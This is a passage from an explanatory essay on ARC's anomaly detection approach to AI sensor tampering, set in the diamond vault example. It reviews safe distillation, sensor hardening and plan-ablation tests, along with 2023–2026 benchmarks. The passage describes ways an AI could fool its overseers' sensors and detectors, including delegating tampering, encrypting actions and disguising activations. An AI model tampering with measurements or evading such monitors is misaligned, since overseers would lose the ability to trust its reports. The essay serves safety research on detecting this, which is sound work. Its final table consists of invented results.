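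An owner could easily fill a trusted set with tampering by accident. In Xu's lever example, switching on both sensors costs two dollars and building the wall costs three. If the owner collected the cheapest plans that had produced good readings as her trusted set, every one of them would be tampering, and the first plan that built the wall would be an anomaly.

### A slow model that people trust

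One substitute for trusted examples is a trusted model that is too slow for everyday use. Christiano and colleagues call this safe distillation. A fast model, f, and a slow model, s, have learned the same task and produce similar outputs on the training inputs, but people trust only s to behave well on unfamiliar inputs. The aim is to work out s's output on a new input without running s.

The method first looks for an argument π that explains why the two models agree, so that

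G(E[(f(x) − s(x))²] | π)

is small. This is the estimated average squared difference between their answers, given the argument. For a new input x*, the method then calculates

G(s(x*) | π, the record of f's computation on x*)

If this estimate differs from f's actual answer, the detector flags the case.

Suppose the fast model and s both judge whether a plan keeps the diamond safe. The fast model computes d, which is 1 if the diamond will be safe, and w, which is 1 if somebody will check the answer. It reports d if w is 1, but always reports "safe" if w is 0. The models agreed during training because somebody always checked, and the explanation for their agreement is that s's answer and d both depend on whether the diamond will be safe.

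If d and w are both 0 for a new plan, the fast model outputs "safe", but the estimator reads d = 0 from the record and predicts that s would give a different answer. For a trapdoor that is new to both models, d is 1, the estimate matches f's answer, and there is no false alarm.

The search could still settle on a worse explanation that fits the training inputs equally well, such as "s's answer follows f's report". Without s, the owner had no standard for detecting this, but she can now run s on a few new cases and compare its answers with the estimates.

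This requires a slow model, s, that evaluates the outcome itself. If s only uses the camera and the pressure plate, the same tampering will fool it. The task also needs an answer that s can reach given enough time, and somebody has to find the argument that links the two models.

Matolcsi doubts that last step is possible. His extreme example is chess. The slow model is minimax, which follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and works backwards to the best move. The time it needs grows exponentially, but nobody doubts its answers. The fast model is a strong chess program. The two often choose the same move, and the detector has to explain why in order to notice when the program plays badly on purpose. The program might choose a move because it leaves the opponent's king exposed, but minimax has no representation of an exposed king, only a huge tree of wins, losses and draws.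 Matolcsi can't imagine matching parts of one computation to parts of the other.

He considers more realistic cases similarly hopeless. The fast model may answer in a single pass through its network while the slow one writes out long chains of reasoning. If either can search the web or consult people, the explanation of their agreement must also cover what the web contains and how people respond.

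The objection is serious because people can trust a slow model like minimax without any examples, since they know exactly what it computes. A slower version of the same neural network would be easier to match with the fast one, but the obvious reason to trust it would be a record of confirmed successes, which the owner lacks.

Safe distillation is still easier than general anomaly detection, because s determines what counts as an anomaly. According to Matolcsi, ARC believes it must be able to do safe distillation before it can solve the general problem.

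### Sensors that are harder to fool

Better sensors can make tampering harder than the task itself. In the lever example, suppose the owner adds two more sensors, each with its own one-dollar lever. Faking every reading would then cost four dollars, while the wall would still cost three, so a search for the cheapest plan with good readings would return the wall. She doesn't need a detector for this, and the good readings she collects could serve as a trusted set.

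The advantage lasts only while doing the task costs less than tampering. If stopping a better-equipped robber requires a five-dollar combination of a wall and a trapdoor, tampering becomes cheaper again. A single lever that rewrites the stored readings would let the system tamper for one dollar, however many sensors there were.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives several reasons why hardening might still work. AI systems can help design sensors and look for their weaknesses. People only have to judge whether a particular record of actions and observations might involve tampering, so they do not need a sensor that always gives the right answer, and they can reject anything that looks odd. They can also watch for plans to build or recruit another agent to do the tampering.

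One suggestion in response to the post was to put a security tag inside the diamond. The tag would hold a secret key and keep proving its identity through a laser and a high-speed camera. An old recording would fail because it could not answer new challenges. A thief would have to extract the key, move the tag into a fake diamond, or reroute its signals between two frames of video.

Christiano has two worries about relying on hardening. First, the predictor may define a sensor reading differently from how the owner does. If a reading is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, a system that takes over the data centre can produce any reading and erase the evidence. Second, he worries about the instability mentioned earlier, because only the defenders' greater physical power would stop the most capable systems from tampering.

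A more modest version hardens the sensors only enough that nobody can fool them by accident. Random actions, and even ordinary competent plans, would then almost never tamper with them. A system that proposes successful tampering would have to be aiming at it. Researchers could look for that aim in the part of the system that proposes plans, even if the predictor does not distinguish tampering from success.

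The second half of this argument is weaker. If a predictor can foresee good readings without distinguishing how they arise, a proposer may be able to find plans that produce them without making that distinction either. One simple tampering plan is also always available, which is to build another agent and give it the job. ARC replies that this agent would itself have to tamper deliberately, so a method that detects deliberate tampering might extend to it.

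### Evidence that the model knows

The third substitute relies on the assumption that a model is unlikely to plan elaborate tampering without representing that it is tampering. Researchers would define what it means for a model to "know" that the sensors are showing something false, design a detector that catches any tampering the model knows about, and then check that the model understands its situation well enough for the detector to work.

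ARC sketches two ways to do that last check. One is to test whether the model has a detailed mechanical picture of the vault, in which light leaves the diamond, enters the lens and becomes a signal. ARC hopes to prove that a model with such a picture can always distinguish tampering from success. The other is to measure how hard it is to get the model to answer questions about the world correctly. If that suddenly became harder, it would warn people that the model was losing track of what was happening.

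Neither check needs a confirmed success in the cases that matter, but both have gaps. Correct answers to questions that people can verify may come from a human simulator. Nobody has a precise definition of knowledge, either. Christiano warns against using a vague one to decide which failures count, because people could then dismiss any failure they don't understand by saying the model "didn't know".

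In the Alignment Research Center discussion, Ramana Kumar argued that this vagueness makes the whole anomaly detection approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, but these conditions seem contradictory. Christiano answered that people can look for counterexamples without settling what "know" means. A counterexample would be a realistic model that carries out a complex plan to tamper, where no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the model's normal behaviour.

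Kumar also suggested how one might arise. The predictor might rely on something that resembles object permanence on the trusted set but is a group of circuits that breaks down elsewhere. The explanation based on those circuits would still apply after the diamond was gone. Christiano thought this was impossible but asked for a concrete case, including what the robber does and which circuits respond. His own best candidate for a hard case comes from arithmetic.

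### When no level of detail would help

The Fermat test, the primality test mentioned earlier, picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes always pass, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 15 fails for a = 2 because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, not 2.

The number 561 passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. The reason is a theorem of Fermat's. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 is a multiple of each:

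- 560 = 2 × 280, so a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
- 560 = 10 × 56, so it does the same for 11.
- 560 = 16 × 35, so it does the same for 17.

Multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by each of the three primes. (If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are zero.) They therefore leave the same remainder when divided by 561.

Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers. A composite number n passes when no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets the same condition because its only prime factor is itself.

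In ARC's analogy, passing the test represents good sensor readings, a prime number represents genuine success, and a Carmichael number represents tampering. Carmichael numbers are rare. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers, so a number drawn at random from those that always pass is composite about 0.6% of the time.

A search can change this. Suppose a computer searches for the smallest number that always passes the test and whose digits add up to 12. It returns 561, which is not prime, because any number with that digit sum is divisible by 3. Similarly, if the vault's owner sets a task that is nearly impossible to do honestly, a search for ways to get good readings is likely to find one that involves tampering.

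An AI system could tamper by a method it does not understand. The computer in this example can try numbers until one passes, without understanding Carmichael numbers, and a planner can likewise try actions until the predictor predicts good readings. Christiano is not worried about tampering that the predictor can't predict, because nothing would lead a search to select it.

If the Fermat test were the only fast test anyone could find, a loose explanation of why numbers pass would cover both primes and Carmichael numbers. A more detailed explanation could exclude some numbers, for instance by size or last digit, but it could not efficiently exclude only the Carmichael numbers. Changing the granularity would trade false alarms against missed anomalies without separating primes from Carmichael numbers.

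A reporter would fail here too, because training cannot teach it to give answers that no efficient procedure can find. Interpretability has the same limit. Hardened sensors might still work, because they make tampering difficult and don't depend on recognising it inside the model.

### The tests that do work

In reality, better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test looks at square roots of 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and n − 1. For n = 561 and a = 2:

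- 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1.
- 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1.
- 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67.

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560.

The evidence was already in the Fermat test's intermediate steps. The usual way to calculate 2⁵⁶¹ is by repeated squaring, which can pass through both 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰. Someone who examines the same computation in more detail can therefore tell the two cases apart, but only if they know that unusual square roots matter.

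The AKS test replaces the number a with the expression a + X, where X is a variable. If n is prime, every coefficient in the expansion of (1 + X)ⁿ except the first and last is a multiple of n. For n = 5, the coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. For the composite number 561, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561. Large numbers would produce far too many terms, so the practical version keeps the expression short by treating Xʳ as 1 for some small r. A composite number will probably still fail this shorter test.

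The mechanisms can also be separated in other examples, such as one based on determinants that Christiano described in the Alignment Research Center discussion. In the smallest case, a determinant is a number of the form ad − bc. It is zero if a and b are both zero, and also if the two products happen to cancel, as in 2 × 6 − 3 × 4. Replacing every nonzero number with a new random one and recalculating shows which happened. The result is still zero if a and b are zero, but almost always becomes nonzero if the products only cancelled by coincidence.

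### Whether a separating test always exists

Knowing that a test exists helps the owner only if she can find it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they could reliably exclude Carmichael numbers, an advance ARC dates to the 1970s. A general method for deriving the second test from the first would have to rediscover something basic about prime numbers without any prior information about them.

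Christiano would accept a method that makes the second test about as easy to learn as the first. The method might specify which parts of the Fermat test to randomize, as long as specifying them takes fewer parameters than the test itself. He thinks this is plausible, especially for AKS, but has no such method.

A scrambled program shows why he compares the difficulty of finding the test with the difficulty of finding the program. Suppose a program outputs 1 if A or B is true, and someone scrambles its code to hide A and B. Unscrambling the code would let us tell the two cases apart, but this test is hard to find from the scrambled code alone. However, the scrambled program has to contain the secret key used to scramble it, so the test takes fewer bits to describe than the program. A training process that can find the program might therefore be able to find the test too.

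Christiano estimated a chance of about 20% that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He had no counterexample, but didn't consider this strong evidence, because the claim covers every possible computation and nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for others to try to refute it. The general claim could fail because of some exotic mathematics while every realistic form of tampering remained easy to detect, so his estimate doesn't imply an 80% chance that tampering is undetectable.

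No later result appears to have settled the question. The closest formal work is ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which asks whether every very surprising property of a circuit has an explanation. It considers reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs, with 3n bits going in and 3n coming out. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, the probability of this would be about

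(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 3, 64 inputs must each avoid a one-in-eight chance, which happens about 0.02% of the time. For n = 10, it is effectively impossible by chance. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable short hint, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever hint it is given. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes wide neural networks as a setting for the conjecture.

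Even a proof of the conjecture would leave the owner's question open, because it would show that surprising behaviour has an explanation a computer can check, but not that a computer can tell which of two explanations applies in a particular case. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

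ARC concludes that if some mechanisms are impossible to separate, a solution that works for arbitrarily capable systems will have to use a more specific property of tampering than the fact that it is unusual. One candidate is that incomplete tampering tends to produce inconsistent sensor readings.

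## Testing for tampering by removing parts of a plan

If a robber puts a photograph of the diamond in front of only one of two cameras, that camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. If a defence is abandoned, the robber may get the diamond, but then both cameras show that it is gone.

ARC hopes to use this difference to separate tampering from harmless new strategies. David Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and may be useful in some cases. His impression was that ARC added it late, after realising that comparing with normal cases would also flag harmless new strategies.

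### Comparing a plan with parts of itself

The test applies to any plan for which the predictor predicts good readings. The owner

1. removes some of the plan's actions,
2. asks the predictor what each sensor would show if the vault carried out only the rest, and
3. repeats this with other selections of actions, flagging the plan if the sensors disagree in any of them.

For two cameras, let A be the set of actions in the plan. Let c₁(S) and c₂(S) be the predicted readings when the vault carries out only the actions in S, with 1 for a diamond and 0 for an empty pedestal. The owner flags the plan if

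c₁(S) ≠ c₂(S) for some S ⊆ A

This test requires no trusted example of genuine success, because she compares each plan only with reduced versions of itself. She has to recognise when two cameras contradict each other, but she doesn't have to know whether the diamond is really there. She also uses the predictor only to predict sensor readings, which engineers trained it to do, so she doesn't need a reporter.

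The test can work even if most past good readings were fake. If an AI system feeds a recording to each camera through a separate action, removing one of those actions exposes the trick, however common it has been. New defences also do not register as tampering. If the AI sends only half of its nanobots against the robber's swarm, the robber may escape with the diamond, but both cameras will then show the empty pedestal.

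### Two cameras and three plans

Suppose a robber is coming and the AI plans to bolt the door and lower a steel shutter. The robber can get past either one alone but not both together, so under the full plan both cameras show the diamond. If the owner removes either action or both, the robber takes the diamond and both cameras show an empty pedestal. The cameras match in every case, so the plan passes.

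Suppose the AI lets the robber take the diamond and puts a photograph in front of each camera. With only the first photograph in place, camera 1 shows a diamond and camera 2 shows an empty pedestal, so the owner flags the plan.

In the third plan, the AI is honest, but the robber will try to take the diamond and tamper with any unguarded camera by putting a photograph in front of it. The AI locks the vault, which is enough to keep him out, and guards both cameras.

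| Actions kept | Diamond | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock and both guards | Safe | Diamond | Diamond |
| Lock and either guard | Safe | Diamond | Diamond |
| Lock only | Safe | Diamond | Diamond |
| Both guards | Gone | Empty | Empty |
| Guard on camera 1 only | Gone | Empty | Diamond |
| Guard on camera 2 only | Gone | Diamond | Empty |
| None | Gone | Diamond | Diamond |

The cameras disagree in two of the eight selections (the second row covers two), so the owner flags the plan. This is a false alarm, because the full plan keeps the diamond safe and the cameras accurate.

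### Plans that people cannot read

If a plan were written in English, the owner could delete half the sentences. But an AI system may write its plans in a form that people can't read, and nobody knows how to divide such a plan into actions.

Matolcsi expects cruder methods could still reveal some tampering. Researchers could randomly delete or change pieces of the input, or add noise to the AI's internal activations. He considers such experiments very promising but doesn't see how they fit with the rest of ARC's work. Heuristic arguments were supposed to provide a more principled way to remove parts, but as far as he knows, nobody has worked out how.

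Crude deletions could also cause false alarms. A predictor trained only on complete plans may make nonsensical predictions when parts are missing, and its predictions for camera 1 and camera 2 may disagree as a result. The owner could check for this by making similar deletions in simple plans that she understands and knows to be free of tampering, then counting how often the predicted readings disagree.

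### Too many selections

A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible selections. At one prediction per second, checking them all would take 12 days. With 40 actions, it would take about 35,000 years.

Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, because he expects some efficient search to work. That seems right in simple cases. Suppose the AI needs ten actions to fool each of two cameras, and all ten have to succeed. Removing any one of the 20 actions then exposes the tampering, so a single prediction is enough.

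But the AI could include spares. If it puts two photographs in front of each camera and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. Random selections work better here. If the owner keeps each action with a probability of one half, a given camera still has a photograph three quarters of the time. The chance that exactly one camera does is

2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 37.5%

so ten random selections would miss the tampering less than 1% of the time. They would work badly on the earlier plan, because a random half rarely includes all ten actions needed to fool a camera. A search therefore has to vary how much it removes. If it finds no disagreement, the owner still can't be sure that none exists.

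### Tampering that does not come apart

The AI may also hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Either way, the plan contains only one relevant action. If the owner removes it, nobody tampers and both cameras show an empty pedestal, while if she keeps it, both show a diamond. The cameras show the same thing in each case, so she misses the tampering. A glass copy of the diamond on the pedestal causes the same problem, because one action fools both cameras.

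ARC argues that plans that create outside agents are not a reason to give up on a method early, since separate tactics can often deal with them. It accepts that a full solution must eventually handle them.

In an online discussion of a related idea, one participant suggested that delegation might even help. To predict what the second AI will do, the predictor has to reason about that AI's reasoning. If it reasons in detail, researchers could examine the second AI's plan in the same way as the first. In the vault example, the owner could then remove the step in which the hired crew reaches camera 2. This would not work if the predictor only assumes that the crew is competent and will do its job.

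The same participant described a way for an AI to protect a plan from changes. The AI builds a machine between itself and its actuators that blocks any action without the right code. If the code depends on the whole sequence of actions, removing one photograph blocks the other too, and the cameras agree. The owner could still expose the plan by removing the machine along with one photograph. But if the AI has encrypted its later actions so that only the machine can carry them out, no selection of actions makes the cameras disagree.

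She might get around this by changing actions as well as removing them. But a few changes could turn almost any honest plan into tampering, so a test that allowed them freely would flag nearly every plan.

### When the AI protects the sensors

As the table shows, honest protection of the cameras causes a false alarm. ARC acknowledged this weakness but, according to Matolcsi, had no proposed solution when he wrote about it in 2025. He considered the problem somewhat serious but was more worried that nobody knew how to implement the test at all.

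Removing only one action at a time would avoid the false alarm in the table, because the cameras agree after each removal. But this depends on the robber using a photograph. If he cuts the cables of unguarded cameras instead, removing one guard leaves one camera dark while the other shows the diamond, and the owner flags the plan again.

The random selections that help with spare photographs make this false alarm more likely. Each has a 25% chance of producing a disagreement in the third plan, so ten selections would flag that plan 94% of the time. The owner could reduce the problem by hardening the cameras herself, so that the AI's plan doesn't have to protect them.

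### Removing parts of the explanation

To handle plans that delegate tampering, ARC proposes removing parts of the explanation of why the plan works, instead of parts of the plan. If the AI hires a crew, the explanation might include both "the crew will fake camera 1" and "the crew will fake camera 2". Without the second part, the predicted camera readings disagree. This test requires an explanation with a separate part for each camera. A teleological explanation, based only on the crew's goal and competence, may not have those separate parts.

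The idea resembles the two-sensor procedure, which leaves out the link between tampering and the agreement of the readings. But that procedure uses the trusted set to decide which links have to stay. Without a trusted set, the owner could also remove facts that an honest success depends on. The idea also continues older work. According to the Alignment Research Center, its top candidate for eliciting latent knowledge in 2021 was to examine why sensor readings are consistent.

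Matolcsi's example is "gravity is constant", which is part of the reason an honest defence works. He has "no idea" whether removing it would make the predicted picture incoherent. The answer depends on what removal means:

- If gravity disappears everywhere, the diamond may float above the pedestal. Both cameras still show it, but the pressure plate registers no weight, so the sensors disagree.
- If gravity disappears only from the part of the explanation that covers camera 1's bracket, that camera may drift away and lose sight of the diamond, while camera 2 still shows it.
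- If the owner treats gravity as a fact that nobody may remove, it causes no disagreement.

The first two would cause false alarms on an honest plan. The third avoids those alarms, but the owner then has to decide which other facts to protect.

The difficulty with removing gravity also arises with ordinary links. Any explanation of a plan without tampering includes the fact that light from the diamond reaches camera 1, and the separate fact that it reaches camera 2. Removing either fact makes the cameras disagree, so the test would flag every plan without tampering unless the owner exempts these links from removal. But exempting them means trusting the cameras, which the AI may have rewired.

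In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that a good explanation should help people identify the assumptions a model's performance depends on, then violate them to find inputs on which the model fails. Such an explanation might give the owner a list of assumptions to remove, but she would still have to work out which removals reveal tampering and which would break any honest plan.

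Matolcsi allows that he may have misunderstood this version of the proposal. Most of the discussions he remembers at ARC were about removing actions.

### How large the parts should be

The owner has to decide how large each part should be, whether she removes actions or pieces of an explanation. In the Alignment Research Center's simulated grid, for example, a robot that pushes rocks around has 200 time steps before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can use that time to trap the robber or to fool the two cameras with diamond-coloured rocks. People can read these plans, but there are several ways to divide them into parts.

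| Size of each part | Honest plan to trap the robber | Plan to fool the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| A single move | May cause a false alarm | Flagged |
| An errand, such as "push a rock in front of camera 1" | Passes | Flagged |
| The whole plan | Passes | Missed |

If each part of the plan is a single move, removing an early step to the left puts the robot one square off for the rest of the plan. It might then accidentally push a diamond-coloured rock in front of one camera when it should be building a trap. A plan of 200 moves also has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible subsets. If the whole plan is one part, the owner can only keep or remove it, and neither choice makes the cameras disagree.

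Dividing the plan into errands works in this example because each fake reading has its own errand and the trap doesn't involve the cameras. But someone has to find that division, and a plan people can't read has no labels showing where each errand begins and ends.

If the owner divides each errand into several moves, she can still remove a whole errand by removing all its moves together, so every selection she had before remains available. Provided she checks every selection, smaller parts can therefore expose more tampering and cause more false alarms, but they can't reduce either. Adding conditions to an explanation involves the same trade-off. The owner doesn't need trusted successes for this test, but she still has to choose a granularity.

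### Related experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested this procedure. The closest work uses disagreements between measurements that already occur in the data. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text-based datasets in which language models predict several measurements of an outcome. In one approach, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish trusted examples from examples whose measurements disagree because of tampering. They exclude all other examples from training.

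The probe sometimes also recognises complete tampering, in which every measurement falsely shows success. This suggests that failed and successful tampering can look similar inside a model, which supports using failed tampering to detect the successful kind. But Roger and colleagues did not create the disagreements by removing parts of a plan, and their probe needs trusted examples, whereas the removal test is meant to work without them.

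## Measuring the errors and handling what is flagged

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared several detectors, including the probe they trained on disagreeing measurements. Their experiments used small language models and were among the first on sensor tampering.

### The 2023 tampering benchmark

One of their four datasets represents the vault with short Python programs. Each program begins with a list that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber then run a few lines of code each, and the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one faked success, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has overwritten the code behind the other two measurements.

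The trusted set has 5,000 programs, built from 29 simple kinds of action that never produce a faked success. Another 20,000 programs also use 76 harder kinds of action. Of these 20,000, 40% are genuine successes, 10% are faked, 35% show three bad measurements and 15% show a mixture. The detector has no labels showing which successes are genuine. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and each method must then separate genuine successes from faked ones.

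| Dataset | Outcome that matters | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories | An AI has earned the profit it was asked for | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | The disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that an edited version should then have | The disagreement probe did notably better than the baselines, but not nearly as well as a probe trained on the true answers |
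| Programs | A function is correct | Its test cases | No method beat the baselines |

One simple baseline trained the model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that it would learn to recognise the real outcome. The other trained it to predict measurements on all the data, in the hope that it would be more confident about genuine successes.

Roger and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen genuine success as more genuine than a randomly chosen fake. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On the diamond programs, the disagreement probe scored 0.93.

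A "dirtiness" probe, trained to tell trusted successes from all others, genuine or faked, scored 0.91. It works only if fakes look less like the trusted set than new genuine successes do. That was true of these programs, but the researchers wrote the actions by hand. In the text and program datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, and Roger and colleagues are unsure whether the poor results there are due to weak methods or unrealistic data.

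AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, so it does not measure how many false alarms the owner would get. In a separate exercise, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, one for fakes and one for genuine successes, to choose thresholds that would miss 5% of the fakes. The resulting thresholds missed 3.8% and 3.5%, but the researchers do not report the matching false alarm rates. If the two curves were equally wide, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that misses 5% of fakes would flag about a third of genuine successes.

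### Exclusion finetuning

One of the methods, exclusion finetuning, tries to do in practice what the two-sensor procedure does in theory. It assumes that the model internally computes whether the diamond is there, along with a separate sign of tampering for each measurement. The model predicts that a measurement will look good if either the diamond is there or that measurement's sign of tampering is on. Training then works as follows:

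1. The model learns to predict each individual measurement on all the data, so it keeps both routes to a good reading.
2. It also learns to predict whether all the measurements look good together. For this task, the researchers exclude every untrusted example in which they do, because some of those are fakes.
3. In the examples that remain, the measurements all look good only when the diamond is there. Training therefore strengthens the link from the diamond to "all good", and nothing builds a link from the signs of tampering to "all good".
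4. In a new case where every measurement looks good, the model's prediction of "all good" serves as the score. A low score suggests tampering.

A new defence should pass, because the diamond is still there and the link from the diamond still works.

The method fails if the model works out "all good" by checking its predictions one by one. The model does the same on trusted successes, so training preserves this check, and a case with three faked measurements passes.

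Exclusion finetuning scored 0.89 on the diamond programs. But a simpler version, which left the excluded examples out of training, scored 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt that their reasoning explains the good result. The method performed poorly on the stories. The idea of explaining each reading separately while leaving the agreement between them unexplained therefore has little experimental support so far.

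### Alice and Bob

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on models that answer as well as they can when the prompt names a character like Alice, but use a faulty rule of thumb when it names one like Bob. In the addition task, which Keenan and colleagues also used, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts that 12 + 14 = 36.

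The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector had to pick out Bob's answers from a mixture of both characters' answers to the hardest quarter. Bob's answers represent the anomalies, and the increase in difficulty is a harmless change that the detector should ignore.

EleutherAI reported that a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 in an earlier version of its experiments. But every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so the detector could succeed just by detecting that name. The 2025 version used 16 names of each type and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted set, which made most of the tasks harder.

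Johnston and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence from inside the models:

- activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer
- attribution, an estimate of how the answer would change if one component's output were replaced, for example by its average
- probe shift, an estimate of how far such replacements would throw off a small classifier that predicts the model's answer

They combined these with different scoring rules. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average of the trusted cases, relative to how much those cases vary in each direction. The local outlier factor measures whether a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. Quantum entropy also uses the unlabelled test cases, to find directions in which they vary more than the trusted cases do.

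Using the trusted set alone, the best combination averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Access to the unlabelled test cases raised the best averages to 0.94 and 0.79. Rephrasing the question and checking whether the answer changed was no better than guessing.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the best scores that any of the detectors trained on trusted data alone achieved:

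| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently on the sentence, hemisphere and science tasks, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the population task, but detection there was still close to guessing. The table also overstates how well the method would work in practice, because nobody could know which detector would do best on a task without labelled anomalies to test it on.

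The science questions show how a harmless change can affect the detectors. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The detectors on Llama averaged 0.42, meaning they tended to score Alice's answers as more suspicious than Bob's. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift, but kept the task to see how the detectors would perform.

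Even a score of 1.00 does not rule out false alarms. Every test question was harder than every trusted one. If a detector gave all the hard questions higher anomaly scores than the easy ones, and gave Bob's the highest, it would separate the characters perfectly and score 1.00. But if the owner set the threshold using trusted cases, the detector would also flag all of Alice's hard questions. EleutherAI's plots for the population task suggest that this could happen. In Mistral's middle layers, Bob's answers differed from Alice's in one direction, and Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones in another. A detector that measures distance without regard to direction would pick up both differences.

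Most of these detectors look for unusual activations rather than checking whether an explanation still applies. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman gives two reasons why this difference matters. A simple search for outliers treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some influence the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that only shows up in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them. ARC would like to find the features that explain why the model does well on the trusted set, then look for outliers in those features alone. The quirky-model results are therefore only indirect evidence about such a detector.

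### Results from 2026

The detector built by Keenan and colleagues makes many small random changes to a model's weights, instead of using its activations, and records how each change affects the model's confidence in its original answers. If the model's confidence on a new case rises and falls with its confidence on trusted cases, the model probably relies on the same mechanism for both.

This detector separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the addition task. It also scored 1.00 on a model trained to make its activations look normal, where detectors based on activations scored between 0.37 and 0.91. But the Alice and Bob test used questions of the same difficulty as the trusted set, so it shows that the detector can tell two mechanisms apart, not that it would accept a normal mechanism on a harder problem.

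Another of their experiments suggests that it might not. They gave photographs of house numbers to a model trained to recognise animals and vehicles. The photographs ended up far from every other type of input, including images with a hidden trigger. Flagging them is reasonable, since the model has no correct label for a house number. But a detector this sensitive to unfamiliar inputs could also flag a new defence that works.

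*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of error, which is unusual. It tests a detector for hidden triggers in models that write by filling in masked words. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 95% to 100% of the triggered inputs. On models without a trigger, thresholds set using clean inputs flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of other clean inputs. This measures false alarms on familiar cases well, but gives no information about new ways of succeeding.

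None of these experiments varied the granularity of an explanation, and the only model under pressure to avoid detection was the one with disguised activations. Roger and colleagues name the lack of such pressure as a limitation of their work and suggest testing detectors on systems that learn to evade them.

### A test with three groups

To measure the effect of granularity, researchers need labelled examples of familiar successes, new genuine successes and tampering. The diamond programs come close to providing these, because they include trusted successes, genuine successes that use harder actions, and fakes. But the benchmark's main score compares only genuine and faked successes, at a single level of detail.

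The grid of rocks that the Alignment Research Center proposed would suit a fuller test, because the simulator always knows where the diamond is. One version might go like this:

1. Train a predictor to forecast the camera colours and the weight on the pressure plate from the robot's moves. Check that it is accurate for all three groups, since a detector can't be expected to find tampering that the predictor doesn't foresee.
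2. Build the trusted set from plans in which the robot surrounds the diamond with a wall of rocks. Include some honest failures, in which the robber gets the diamond and the sensors show it.
3. Keep back some new examples of walls as the familiar successes. For the new successes, use plans that trap the robber while he is asleep. For tampering, use plans that put diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock as heavy as the diamond on the plate.
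4. Set the detector's threshold using trusted cases only, then record how many cases it flags in each group.
5. Repeat this with different tolerances, starting points and assumptions, changing one at a time.

The groups should be alike in every other way. If only the tampering plans moved rocks near the cameras, a detector could succeed just by tracking the robot's location, so some honest plans should also pass close to the cameras. The Redwood stories include a similar precaution. In some of them, the AI really earns its profit, but by methods such as hacking or forgery that sound like tampering.

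Here are some invented results for three starting points:

| Where the explanation starts | Familiar successes flagged | New successes flagged | Tampering missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall of rocks | 1% | 95% | 2% |
| The diamond on its plate | 1% | 6% | 5% |
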